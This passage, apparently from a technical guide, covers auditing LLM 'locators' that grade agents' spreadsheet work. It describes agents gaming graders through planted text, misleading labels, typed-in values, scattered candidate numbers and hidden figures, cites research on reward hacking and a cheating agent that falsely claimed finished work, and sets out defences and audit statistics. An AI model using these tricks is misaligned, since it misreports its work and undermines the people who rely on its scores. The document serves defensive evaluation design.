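Li also tested whether false content that contained no instructions could mislead AI products. Four chat assistants and four coding agents each read five doctored documents ten times, and in 64% of the 400 trials they accepted the false version without comment. Only one document was a spreadsheet, and none of the tasks involved grading, so the figure is a poor guide to how often a locator would go wrong. The documents misled Claude's chat assistant in 80% of trials but Claude Code, which unpacks files and inspects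 their parts, in only 24%. The way a product reads a file therefore matters a lot. This difference is more useful than the overall figure because the builder of a grader controls how the locator reads a workbook.

### What steering can gain

Text planted in a workbook can lead a judge to pass the work, but it can only change which address a locator returns. If the agent's real answer is correct, a different address can only lose credit. If the answer is wrong, a different address produces a pass only when another cell holds a passing value.

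In a variant of the running example, the reference value is still 1,240.0 and the tolerance 2%. This time the agent's live model gives the wrong answer, but two other cells would pass:

| Address | Value | What it is | Value check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuation!D18 | 1,310.2 | Result of the live model | Fail |
| Summary!C5 | 1,238.0 | Typed-in number labelled as enterprise value | Pass |
| Sensitivity!E7 | 1,222.9 | Enterprise value at a discount rate of 9.5% instead of 9% | Pass |

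The target record calls for the cell that calculates the figure. No working model produces the number in Summary!C5, so the workbook should fail, but it passes if a label or note leads the locator to that cell.

The agent can use this opening only if it knows a number close to 1,240.0. It might have calculated one separately in Python, remembered a published figure, or found the answer in a file it could reach. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited ten agent benchmarks and identified eight recurring types of flaw, including leaving the answers where the agent can find them and letting submitted text steer a judge. Their auditing tool achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving any tasks.

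A simple formula shows how much protection the locator design gives. Let *p* be the share of the agent's figures that are correct, *h* the share of wrong figures for which some other cell would pass, and *s* the chance that steering leads the locator to that cell. Steering then adds this much to the pass rate:

(1 − *p*) × *h* × *s*

If 60% of figures are correct, 10% of the wrong ones have a passing value elsewhere in the workbook, and steering works half the time, the pass rate rises by 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 2 percentage points. Steering a judge equally often would add 20 points, because a judge doesn't need a passing cell. But an agent that always knows an acceptable number can raise the share of wrong figures with a passing value elsewhere, *h*, to 1, and then the locator design protects only through its other checks.

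An agent that hasn't found the answer can enter many candidates. With a tolerance of 2%, 23 typed-in numbers spaced about 4% apart would cover every possible reference value from 800 to 2,000. A locator that is given the reference value could pick the right one every time, compared with about 4% of the time if it chose at random.

Workbooks can contain such lists even when the agent isn't trying to mislead the locator. Lu and colleagues require every GAUGE workbook to include a sensitivity table, which shows how the valuation changes with its assumptions. In the example, the live model divides a cash flow of $91.7 million by the discount rate minus a 2% growth rate. Raising the discount rate by half a point produces the passing value in Sensitivity!E7. A locator looking for a number near 1,240.0 could return that cell.

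The third opening works even if no cell in the workbook holds a passing value. When the grader excludes abstentions from the score, an agent can improve its score by hiding a wrong figure. It could leave the figure unlabelled, give several cells the same label so that the locator reports an ambiguity, or add text that leads the locator to report the figure as absent. Training could encourage this even if the agent doesn't intend it.

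### Evidence from model graders

Most published tests of planted text concern language models used as judges. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) compares the grades essays received with and without strongly worded commands added to them. The commands raised grades by an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale, with a range of 2 to 16. The grading prompt had no protection against such text, so a grader with some protection should do better.

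Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important You should give me full credits!*, tested five models as graders on 30 questions, with 100 student answers to each. The attacks used the same text for every question, and the attacker knew neither the question nor the marking scheme. The first kind of attack used handwritten commands. In the second, another model refined the commands using only the resulting scores. The third added 32 invented grading examples in which every answer received full marks.

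On average, the planted text raised the score 56.9% of the time. Any increase counted as a success, so ordinary variation in grading may explain some of the increases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted most of the commands but was vulnerable to the invented examples, which were the most effective attack overall.

These success rates don't carry over directly to a locator. An attack on a judge succeeds if it raises the score at all, while an attack on a locator has to lead it to one of a few useful cells. They do show, though, that a model can treat submitted text as instructions, even when that text has nothing to do with the particular question. In *Too Easily Fooled?* (2025), instructions hidden in exam files changed models' answers to simple multiple-choice questions. That is a little closer to a locator's task, because a locator also picks one option from several, though it chooses cells rather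 than answers.

Judges can also be too generous when the text contains no commands. In *How flawed RL environments can produce misleading AI agent scores*, Mukherji, Mantravadi and colleagues describe audits of training environments built by their own company, Centific. In one task, an agent designed to cheat made no tool calls and wrote a paragraph claiming that it had finished the work. It got full marks on four lines of the rubric, while the agent that did the work made 75 tool calls and scored zero on three of those lines. The cheating agent beat the honest one on 13 of 16 tasks.

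Centific sells this kind of auditing, so it has a reason to publicize the problem, but its remedy makes sense. It now scores the state of the systems after the agent has finished, rather than the agent's account of what it did. Reading the value from a cell follows the same principle, although the cell's label is still the agent's account of what the value means.

Good presentation can mislead a grader of Excel work even when nobody is attacking it. *DUET* tested a grader on tasks whose expected deliverables included an Excel workbook, using pairs of outputs selected because superficial features favoured the worse one. The grader agreed with the benchmark's own evaluator on 68.4% of the pairs, and on 78.5% after the system had improved its prompt. Random choices would give 50%. These cases were deliberately difficult, and the grader was judging overall quality, but a locator could make a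 similar mistake when the neatest summary sheet holds the wrong figure.

### What training reinforces

An agent in training can adapt to its grader over thousands of attempts. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a model trained on school mathematics got its reward from a small judge that was given the correct answer. The judge's scores rose sharply, while the model's real accuracy peaked early, because the model had learned to raise its scores by adding extra brackets and HTML tags. A judge that has the correct answer may therefore still compare answers badly. With a locator, code does the comparison, so extra brackets can't make a wrong number pass, although they might affect which cell the locator chooses.

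Models can also learn to praise their own work. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier research in which models produced long self-evaluations that fooled judges. The equivalent in a workbook would be a notes sheet full of assurances that a particular figure is final and checked.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied which trick a model learns first. They trained a small model on mathematics problems in 36 main runs, using seven judges. For each trick, they multiplied how often the model already produced it by how often the judge accepted it. The trick with the highest product came first in all 12 runs where the model learned to exploit the judge, while the trick the judge accepted most often came first in only six of them.

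The researchers had to teach the model these tricks before the main training. Without that step, only 19 of 174,760 responses contained any of them, and the models in the comparison runs did not exploit the judge within 300 training steps. The model also exploited the judge only on hard problems, where an accepted trick received about 2.6 times as much reinforcement as on easy ones.

For workbooks, this result suggests that typed-in figures are more likely than planted commands to be the first problem. Agents rarely have a reason to write commands to a grader, but some already type in numbers they should calculate. In GAUGE, the share of completed workbooks with too many typed-in forecasts ranged from zero for several agents, including Claude Fable 5, to 38% for GPT-OSS-120B. Another ten workbooks had so few forecast formulas that GAUGE rejected them before scoring. The habit is common enough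 that training could reinforce it if the typed-in numbers sometimes pass. One such pass would matter most on hard spreadsheet tasks with only a few successful attempts.

### Defences and what they cost

Hiding the reference value from the locator prevents it from searching a sensitivity table for a match, but causes some extra false fails when labels are unclear. It doesn't help against a single typed-in number with a convincing label, or when the agent has found the reference value. The grader's author should therefore also keep the value out of every file and website the agent can reach.

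The locator's tools need limits too. If it can run arbitrary code, planted text could lead it to open the grader's files, read the reference value or edit the workbook before the value check. It should have read-only access to a copy of the workbook, with no internet connection and no access to the grader's files. Its reply should contain only the fixed fields, because a free-text explanation could carry planted text to a judge used later. Even with these limits, planted text can lead the locator to return the wrong address in a valid reply. Tight limits on searching may also cause it to miss figures in large workbooks that contain no planted text.

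Before the workbook's text begins, the prompt should tell the locator to treat everything in the workbook as data. Li and colleagues found that warnings in the grading prompt changed the scores of honest answers by less than 1%, but attacks still succeeded more than 30% of the time on most models. In one small model they examined more closely, a warning placed before the student's answer reduced attention to the planted command by 54.5%, while two different warnings placed after the answer reduced it by 28% and 32%.

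Guard models screen text before the grader reads it. The best one tested, PIGuard, detected 94% of the handwritten commands and 78% of the invented examples. Judging from its reported scores, it wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of honest answers. Another guard detected 96% of the commands but only 3% of the invented examples. Since guards work best on familiar attacks, a misleading label that contains no command would probably get past them.

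Keeping comments and hidden content out of the locator's view removes some of the places where someone can hide text to steer it. The code should leave both in the file, because visible formulas may depend on hidden sheets. In a sample of 917 ordinary spreadsheets, Li found hidden sheets in 6%, comments in 5% and hidden rows in 5%, so this defence will affect honest work. A comment might give the unit of a figure, and a modeller might put the whole calculation on a hidden sheet. If the locator finds no answer in the visible content, the code should check the hidden content for a plausible one and send any it finds to a person.

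Checking for rows and sheets marked as hidden misses other invisible text, such as white text on a white background. Li's defence, Prism, works out what an Office program would display and passes only that to the model. It wrongly flagged only five of 193 ordinary Office files, none of them spreadsheets, but it missed text in a tiny font. *PhantomLint* (2025), which describes another hidden-text detector, also reports very few false alarms. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes first converting submissions to a standard text form, which can remove tricks that use unusual characters or spacing. None of these methods deals with a visible but misleading label.

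The precedent check, which traces a formula back to its inputs, would reject Summary!C5 because that cell contains no formula. But the agent could subtract a typed-in adjustment of 72.2 from the live result of 1,310.2. The new formula would give 1,238.0 and depend on all the right inputs, so it would pass the check. It would also pass the test that changes an input, because raising the discount rate to 10% would give 1,074.2, which is within 2% of the correct 1,085.0.

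To catch this, the code can list typed-in numbers that affect the result and don't come from the brief, so that a person can check the large ones. Some will be legitimate, such as an adjustment for the part of a subsidiary that the company doesn't own. Checking the formulas behind the target is also better than setting a formula quota for the whole workbook. Lu and colleagues found formulas in about 92 to 94% of the forecast cells in professional brokers' models, which is below GAUGE's 95% standard.

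Another defence is to search twice. For the second search, the code gives the locator a view that keeps the numbers, formulas and short labels but leaves out notes, comments and long passages of text. It also replaces the sheet names with neutral ones and restores the original names afterwards. If a note in the example points to Summary!C5, the first search may return that cell while the second returns Valuation!D18.

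When the two searches disagree, a person should decide. The code shouldn't automatically prefer the second search, because an accurate note may be the only text that identifies the base case. Searching twice doubles the number of model calls, and a misleading short label remains in both versions.

Finally, the code can log suspicious text for a person to read, such as text addressed to a grader, long passages in hidden cells, and typed-in numbers whose labels match the target. Font colour is also easy to check. Poeltl and colleagues expect the usual financial convention of blue for typed-in numbers and black for calculations, so the code can log a typed-in enterprise value that is black. But the agent controls the colours too. In one GAUGE workbook, Step 3.7 Flash invented several balance-sheet figures, including goodwill of 15,000 in every year, and correctly coloured them blue.

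A log entry shouldn't automatically fail a workbook, since honest modellers often leave notes for reviewers. People can't read every entry from a large training run, so they'll have to read a sample.

Almost any grader whose brief asks for live formulas can hide the reference value, restrict the reply and check precedents with little extra work. Removing content and searching twice are more likely to interfere with grading honest work, so a builder should first test whether the locator needs them.

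### Testing with planted text

The builder can test a locator directly by planting text in workbooks where the correct addresses are already known. Each workbook needs three versions: the original, one with harmless extra text, and one with text that points to the wrong cell. The harmless version shows how often the address changes even when the added text isn't misleading. Commands, misleading labels, hidden content and duplicate labels should be tested separately, because a locator may return the right cell with one and the wrong cell with another.

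Some test workbooks should have a wrong answer in the correct cell and a passing value in the cell the text promotes. These workbooks test whether the precedent check and other defences prevent a false pass after the locator picks the wrong cell. If the text doesn't change the locator's chosen address in any of 100 independent tests, the true rate of changes could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

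Testing the whole grader with scripted agents also helps. Mukherji and colleagues run four on every task before any real model: one that solves the task properly, one that cheats, one that does nothing and one that acts at random. For a spreadsheet grader, the cheating agent could submit a neatly labelled number with no calculations behind it. If that workbook passes a task that requires live formulas, the grader isn't ready. Wang and colleagues' checklist for benchmark designers also includes adversarial testing before release.

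A fixed set of tests covers only known tricks, so monitoring has to continue during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compared the training judge with a stronger judge from a different model family by having both grade the same answers every 20 training steps. A growing gap between their scores suggested that the model was learning to exploit the training judge, while a constant gap could just mean that one judge was more lenient.

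The same comparison works with two locators, the one used in training and a stronger one. If the pass rate keeps rising with the training locator but not with the stronger one, the agent may be learning to steer the search. The same label could still lead both locators to the wrong cell, so a person should also check a sample of the addresses on which they agree.

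## Auditing the locator and using the results

The only way to learn how often a locator finds the right cell is to compare its addresses with cells that people have marked by hand. If each target takes three minutes, two people can each mark the same 300 targets in about 30 hours of combined work. These error rates show whether the grader is good enough to use and how far off its scores are likely to be.

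### The audit procedure

1. Group the graded workbooks by agent, task type, size and outcome (pass, fail or abstention). Pick workbooks at random from every group and a few targets from each workbook, and record what share of each group the sample contains.
2. Have two people separately mark every acceptable cell for each target, or note that the workbook doesn't contain the figure. Give them the target record and the workbook, but not the locator's reply or the reference value.
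3. Have a third person, who also hasn't seen the locator's reply, settle any disagreements.
4. Take the addresses and verdicts from the original grading log, since a new run could return different ones.
5. Compare each address with the marked cells, and each verdict with the one the marked cell should have received.

The groups matter because a simple random sample may contain very few hard cases. The median input file that Garre and colleagues collected has about 3,600 filled cells, but the largest has more than 300,000. An audit of mostly small files would reveal little about the locator's accuracy on large ones.

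Auditors who have seen the locator's answer tend to look for reasons to accept it, and those who have seen the reference value may look for a cell that matches it. Auditors should mark every acceptable cell, because several can lead to the same figure. In the running example, Summary!B4 links to Valuation!D18 and the code can convert B4's unit, so an audit that accepted only D18 would wrongly count B4 as an error.

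When the two people disagree, the target record is often vague. If both readings are reasonable, the task's author should fix the record and have both people mark the target again.

The table shows results for an invented audit of 320 targets. The workbooks contain 300 of the figures, 180 correct and 120 wrong, and the other 20 are missing.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-location rate | Acceptable addresses ÷ figures present | 285 of 300 (95%) |
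| Wrong-abstention rate | Abstentions ÷ figures present | 6 of 300 (2%) |
| Correct-abstention rate | Abstentions ÷ figures missing | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| False-fail rate | Fails ÷ correct figures | 9 of 180 (5%) |
| False-pass rate | Passes ÷ wrong or missing figures | 1 of 140 (0.7%) |

The top three rows describe the locator, and the bottom two describe the whole grader. If the address is right but the verdict is wrong, the error is in the recalculation, the unit conversion or the comparison.

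When the locator abstains, its log should record why. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that either certifies an answer to a maths or science question or declines to. In one run of 100 problems, 12 ended in technical errors. Of the other 88, 52 ended because the system wrote a malformed proof, which no judge saw. Anyone who counted those 52 as rejections by judges would have misunderstood the system's main weakness. A locator's log should separate "absent" and "ambiguous" from time-outs, unreadable replies and failed address checks.

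### Why the audit has to include passes

Few people dispute a pass, so complaints about a grader mostly concern fails. But a review that checks only the fails can only raise the score. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 figures and 600 are correct. The grader fails 30 of the correct figures and passes 20 of the wrong ones, so it reports a pass rate of 59%. Reviewing the fails restores the 30 correct figures and raises the reported rate to 62%. The true rate is 60%, so the review has made the score less accurate.

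*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of models that judge the work of transaction agents, describes an extreme case in which the judge recognised only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. If such a judge reports no failures, we can't use that result to set an upper limit on the true failure rate. Only independent human labels can provide one.

Checking equal numbers of passes and fails is a good use of reviewers' time, but the results then need to be weighted by the number of passes and fails in the whole run. Suppose a run has 800 passes and 200 fails, and reviewers check 150 of each. They find that 3 of the passes (2%) and 15 of the fails (10%) are wrong, so the raw error rate is 18 in 300, or 6%. At those rates, the whole run would have about 16 false passes and 20 false fails, an error rate of 3.6%.

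Those percentages are shares of the passes and fails. To get the false-pass and false-fail rates in the table, the builder instead divides the false passes by the estimated number of wrong figures, and the false fails by the estimated number of correct ones. Here 16 of 196 wrong figures passed (8%), and 20 of 804 correct ones failed (2.5%).

### How much the sample can show

A rate of 285 in 300 is an estimate, and another sample would give a slightly different one. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible true rates and works well for rates near 100%. For an observed rate *p* in a sample of *n*, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

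(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.95 and *n* = 300, the interval runs from 91.9% to 96.9%. Even 300 out of 300 would only show that the true rate is probably above 98.7%. For nine in ten flawless workbooks with 30 figures each to pass every check, the rate must be at least 99.65%, and a sample of 300 is too small to confirm that.

The formula assumes that the 300 results are independent. Targets from the same workbook aren't, because one confusing header can cause several mislocations. A common correction divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of targets per workbook and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a workbook. The table assumes a correlation of 0.2:

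| Sample of 300 targets | Effective sample size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 300 workbooks, 1 target each | 300 | 91.9–96.9% |
| 100 workbooks, 3 targets each | 214 | 91.2–97.2% |
| 30 workbooks, 10 targets each | 107 | 89.1–97.8% |

Taking a few targets from many workbooks is therefore better than taking many targets from a few, although the markers will spend more time opening and understanding new workbooks.

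The correlation is rarely known in advance, and a cluster bootstrap avoids the need to guess it. The code draws workbooks at random with replacement, keeps all the targets from each one, recalculates the rate, and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Gupta and colleagues did this for a result of 92 correct out of 105, where the 105 answers came from only 47 different problems. Their interval runs from 77.7% to 95.8%. The Wilson formula, which ignores the repeated problems, would give 80.0% to 92.6%.

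Results for a single agent are much less precise. If the audit includes 50 of an agent's figures and the locator finds 48, the interval runs from 86.5% to 98.9%, and allowing for clustering would widen it. A builder who wants to compare agents fairly needs a larger sample from each.

### Layout tests

A layout test changes where things are in a workbook without changing any figures, and checks that the verdict stays the same. It needs no new human marking, because the right cell is already known:

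1. Make a copy of an audited workbook and attach a temporary name to the correct cell.
2. Open the copy in Excel or LibreOffice and insert rows above the table, rename the sheet, or move the table elsewhere.
3. Recalculate, and confirm that the named cell still holds the same value.
4. Note the cell's new address, delete the name, and run the grader.
5. Compare the address with the expected one, and the verdict with the original.

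The edit should happen in a spreadsheet program because openpyxl doesn't update formulas when it inserts rows, which could break the workbook. Sheets should also be renamed with care, because changing "Bull case" to "Sheet2" removes information the locator needs if that name is the only text that identifies the scenario.

Checking the address as well as the verdict matters most when the agent's figure is wrong, because the grader would then fail almost any cell the locator chose. The builder should also rerun some unchanged copies. If 2% of the unchanged copies and 5% of the edited ones get a different address from the original, the layout changes probably account for about 3 percentage points, and the rest is ordinary variation between runs.

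Trivial changes in how a correct answer is written can make a mathematics grader reject it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in the graders used for training. One study rewrote correct answers in mathematically identical forms and ran them through four configurations of widely used checkers. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. In one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on answers it was supposed to handle.

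Layout tests measure consistency, not accuracy. A locator that always picks the bull case will pass them all, so the tests can't replace the hand-marked sample.

### How others have validated their judges

There seem to be no published audits of the addresses a locator returns, but several benchmark teams have compared a judge's verdicts with those of experts. The largest such comparison for financial work is in *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 100 investment-banking tasks. Two bankers separately labelled 1,356 criteria, and a third settled their disagreements. The table shows this comparison alongside the validations for BLUEFIN and GAUGE and the tests that Gupta and colleagues ran on their answer grader.

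| Grader | What the test covered | Grader's result | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLUEFIN judge | 384 pass-or-fail criteria | Macro-F1 of 0.839 | Krippendorff's alpha of 0.826 |
| GAUGE judge | 460 cases, three experts | 86.7% agreement with consensus | 89.4% |
| BankerToolBench judge | 1,356 criteria from 13 tasks | 88.2% agreement with consensus | 84.6% |
| Gupta and colleagues' answer grader | 473 constructed cases | 470 correct | Not needed |

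These figures aren't directly comparable. Macro-F1 averages performance on passes and fails, so a judge can't score well by passing everything. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Kundurthy and colleagues present their alpha as the result of a study of agreement between annotators, but in their abstract they attribute it to the judge.

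Lau and colleagues note that their judge agreed with the consensus more often than the two bankers agreed with each other. A closer comparison is each banker's agreement with the consensus, which was 90.9% for one and 85.8% for the other. The judge's 88.2% falls between them, even though the bankers helped form the consensus. The 1,356 criteria come from only 13 tasks. If results within a task have a correlation of just 0.05, the margin of error on the 88.2% is about 4 points instead of 1.7.

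An overall agreement rate does not show which way a judge errs. The BankerToolBench judge passed 93.3% of the criteria that the experts passed, but also 18.6% of those they failed. For criteria about following instructions, the latter figure was 39.6%. At the judge's overall rates, an agent that truly meets 60% of criteria would score about 63%, and one that meets 20% would score about 34%. With the locator from the earlier example, which is right 95% of the time, the same two agents would score 57% and 19%. The judge therefore inflates the scores of weak agents much more than those of strong ones, while the locator slightly lowers both.

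#### Repeat runs and rival judges

Consistent results across runs don't show that a judge is accurate. The BankerToolBench judge's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.4 points across three runs, and only 2.2% of the GAUGE judge's scores changed on a repeat run, but either judge could be repeating the same mistakes.

Lu and colleagues' judge, Claude Opus 4.8, comes from the same company as the two top-scoring agents, so they also had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol regrade 96 submissions. The two judges gave exactly the same score on 73.5% of items. GPT-5.6-sol was stricter by about 5 points on the items it judged, but it was just as strict with OpenAI's agents as with the others, and Claude Fable 5 still came first. This is good evidence against favouritism in the ranking. It also shows that changing the judge can lower an agent's score by several points.

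#### Constructed cases

Gupta and colleagues tested their grader, which checks whether an answer matches a known one, on made-up cases such as correct answers with extra punctuation, whole numbers that were off by one, and blanks. It made three mistakes, each time accepting a blank answer. A similar test set for a locator would take little work to build and would include workbooks with the answer cell deleted.

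Constructed cases are usually easier than real ones, though. The researchers also checked the grader on 105 real answers. Simple code could check 72 of them, and the grader was right on all 72. The other 33 were in free-form text that the code couldn't match, so the grader's accuracy on those is unknown. A locator audit would have the same gap if it used label matching instead of human markers, because it would leave out figures with unusual labels.

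### Why agreement on verdicts doesn't measure location accuracy

A grader can give the right verdict after reading the wrong cell. If the agent's answer for enterprise value is wrong, that answer should fail, and it almost always will, even if the locator returns the net debt cell instead. Weaker agents get more of these accidentally correct verdicts.

Suppose an agent gets only 10% of its figures right, and the locator finds the right cell only half the time. A wrong cell passes by chance 2% of the time, as before. The share of wrong verdicts is then:

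0.10 × 0.50 × 0.98 + 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.02 = 0.058

The verdicts would be right for 94% of figures, which is higher than any agreement rate in the table, even though half the locations are wrong. If a better agent gets 60% of its figures right, the same grader's verdicts would be right for only 70% of them. A validation based on weak agents' work can therefore make a locator look reliable even though its errors will cause more wrong verdicts as agents improve.

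The BLUEFIN and GAUGE judges must cite the cells behind each verdict. Experts could check those citations to measure a judge's location rate, but the published validations cover only the verdicts. BLUEFIN's overview also shows an address check for its question-answering tasks, which requires the agent's answer to name a source cell on the path from the inputs to the answer. However, the published grading prompt for those tasks compares only the values.

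### Correcting a pass rate

A builder who knows the grader's error rates can estimate the true pass rate from the observed one. Let TPR be the share of correct figures that pass, and FPR the share of wrong or missing figures that pass. The observed pass rate is then:

observed = TPR × true + FPR × (1 − true)

Rearranging gives:

true = (observed − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models used as judges. In the earlier example, the locator was right 95% of the time and a wrong cell had a 2% chance of passing. That makes TPR 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.951, and FPR 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. The observed pass rate was 57.1%, so the estimate is:

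(0.571 − 0.001) / (0.951 − 0.001) = 0.60

TPR and FPR are estimated from an audit, so they are uncertain. If 171 of 180 correct figures passed, the true TPR could plausibly be between 90.8% and 97.3%, which puts the corrected pass rate between about 59% and 63%. That range is wider than the correction. Even if none of 140 wrong or missing figures passed, the true FPR could be about 2%, so an audit of that size can't show that it is as low as 0.1%.

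*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate and a way to divide the labelling work that narrows the interval. A grader's builder could also bootstrap the whole calculation. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for a classifier that decides whether pairs of items from different reviewers are similar. Each of its 10,000 bootstrap rounds resamples the papers and the classifier's error rates together, then applies the correction. The builder could resample workbooks in the same way.

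#### When the correction fails

The biggest danger is that the locator's error rates differ between agents. In the earlier example, two agents should both score 60%, but they get 58.8% and 51.3% because the locator finds 98% of the first agent's figures and 85% of the second's. If the builder corrects both scores with the average location rate of 91.5%, they become 64.1% and 55.9%. The correction widens the gap between two equally good agents from 7.5 points to 8.2, while making the results look more trustworthy.

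*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) states that one set of audited error rates can serve several models only if the judge makes errors at the same rates for all of them. The study of AI reviewers relied on a similar assumption, which it calls plausible but untested. It applied its measured error rates to pairs of two human reviewers, although its human-labelled sample contained no such pairs. A builder who audits five agents and uses the results to correct a sixth is also assuming that the locator's error rates are the same for the sixth.

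Simulations can hide this problem. Lau and colleagues added random judge errors to their results 500 times, and the top two models kept their places every time. But they used the same error rates for every model, so the simulation didn't test what would happen if the judge were more lenient with one model's work.

A safer method is to audit each agent separately and correct its score by the average error in its own sample. This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* compares with the Rogan–Gladen method. Suppose the second agent scores 51.3% on 2,000 figures. In an audit of 100 of them, people find 61 correct figures and the grader passes 52. The grader's score on the sample was 9 points too low, so the corrected score is 60.3%. With only 100 audited figures, though, the margin of error is about 6 points either way.

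The correction also becomes unstable when TPR and FPR are close, because it divides by the difference between them. The locator's difference is 0.95, so an error of one point in the observed rate becomes 1.05 points in the corrected rate. For the BankerToolBench judge on criteria about following instructions, the difference is 0.54, so one point becomes almost two. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the formula assumes TPR is higher than FPR, meaning the judge does better than guessing.

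The correction applies to an average over many figures. It doesn't show which fails were false, so it can't fix the score of an individual workbook or the reward for a single training attempt.

### What location errors do in training

In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used method of training on groups of attempts at the same task, attempt *i* with reward *rᵢ* gets this advantage:

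*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

Suppose all eight attempts in a group get the figure right. If all eight pass, every advantage is zero. If the locator picks the wrong cell in one workbook and that attempt fails, the rewards are seven ones and a zero, with a mean of 0.875 and a standard deviation of 0.331. The failed attempt gets an advantage of −2.65, and the other seven get +0.38. The model then learns to avoid whatever made that workbook different, even though its answer was correct.

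If each correct attempt has a 5% chance of a false fail, about a third of groups of eight correct attempts will contain at least one false fail (1 − 0.95⁸ = 34%). Some methods filter out groups in which every attempt gets the same reward, because the model learns nothing from them. On tasks the model has already mastered, this filter keeps only the groups with grading errors.

Partial credit doesn't solve the problem by itself. If eight flawless workbooks have 30 figures each and the locator misses one figure in one workbook, that workbook's reward is 29/30 instead of 1. Dividing by the standard deviation scales this small difference back up, so the advantages are again −2.65 and +0.38. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, which shrinks the advantages to −0.029 and +0.004. That makes it worth considering for a builder who uses partial credit with a locator.

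False passes have the opposite effect. If all eight attempts are wrong and one passes by mistake, it gets +2.65.

#### Random errors

Training can tolerate quite a lot of mislocations if they are random. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) trained a small model to write Python code, using groups of eight attempts and a checker with deliberate random errors. Gupta and Joshi describe its prediction that learning slows in proportion as TPR − FPR falls. With a perfect checker, the model reached 20.8%. When the difference was only 0.3, it reached 16.0% if most errors were false fails and 14.6% if most were false passes. The locator's difference is 0.95, so the slowdown should be small.

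The effect of errors also depends on how they are distributed within a group. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) found that reversing the rewards of entire groups up to 15% of the time kept the best result within 2 points of training without errors, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. A locator that errs on single attempts resembles the second case, although nearly all its errors are false fails.

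#### Consistent errors

Errors that depend on the layout are more worrying because the model being trained can learn to avoid them. Suppose half the attempts put their results on a summary sheet, where the locator is right 98% of the time, and half put them below the calculations, where it is right 85% of the time. If every figure is correct, the average rewards are about 0.98 and 0.85. Training on each group of attempts makes the model slightly more likely to use a summary sheet, and the effect accumulates over thousands of groups.

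That may be harmless if people also find summary sheets easier to read. But the locator may work best with a layout that people dislike, such as one long sheet that repeats the full label beside every number. The agent would then learn to use that layout.

Consistent false fails can also lower final performance. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cover, 38.5% of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected were correct. The checker had rejected them mostly because of differences in language, format or notation. The trained model scored 51.8% with those errors left in and 54.5% after the researchers corrected them.

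False passes that the model being graded can trigger do far more damage than unrelated ones. In a controlled arithmetic experiment, a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" cut the model's accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. A low false-pass rate in an audit is therefore reassuring only if the false passes have no common cause. Two false passes on typed-in figures with the same persuasive label are more worrying than five with unrelated causes.

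Lau and colleagues judged their grader good enough for training partly because its accuracy was above 85%, a threshold from earlier work. They trained two small models with the grader's scores as the only reward, and performance on 20 held-out tasks rose as much as thirteenfold from a very low start. They saw no signs of reward hacking, but acknowledge that they can't rule it out because the grader sometimes passes bad work. An accuracy threshold alone can't show that a grader is good enough for training, because accuracy counts random errors the same as errors the model can exploit.

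When one attempt in a group of eight gets a different grade from the other seven, a second locator from another developer can search that attempt's workbook again before the model trains on the group. This recheck takes little compute, and it covers the attempts with the largest advantages, where a grading mistake matters most. It has to include lone passes as well as lone fails, or it will repeat the mistake of auditing only failures.

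### When to audit again

An audit describes one locator reading particular agents' work, so its results go out of date when either changes. The builder should repeat it when:

- the locator's model changes, including when a provider updates a model without changing its name
- the prompt, the view of the workbook, the search tools or the number of votes changes
- a new agent enters the benchmark, or a new version of an existing one lays out its work differently
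- the tasks start to include new kinds of workbook, such as bank valuations or files in another language
- the abstention rate or the pass rate moves sharply without an obvious reason
- training has changed the agent substantially

The last of these requires regular audits during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers at first, but only 17% once the model producing them had become stronger. An audit of only the early workbooks would not have shown this decline.

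A full audit after every change to the locator would take a lot of work. A quicker routine is to keep about 100 marked workbooks as a fixed test set and run the grader on them after each change. A full audit is worth doing if more addresses change than between two runs of the old version. Problems with a new agent's layouts won't show up in the fixed set, so each new agent needs its own marked sample.

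When the locator changes, the builder should also regrade the old workbooks or give the benchmark a new version number, as Vals AI did when it changed its judge. Otherwise, a new agent may appear to beat an old one only because the locator has improved.
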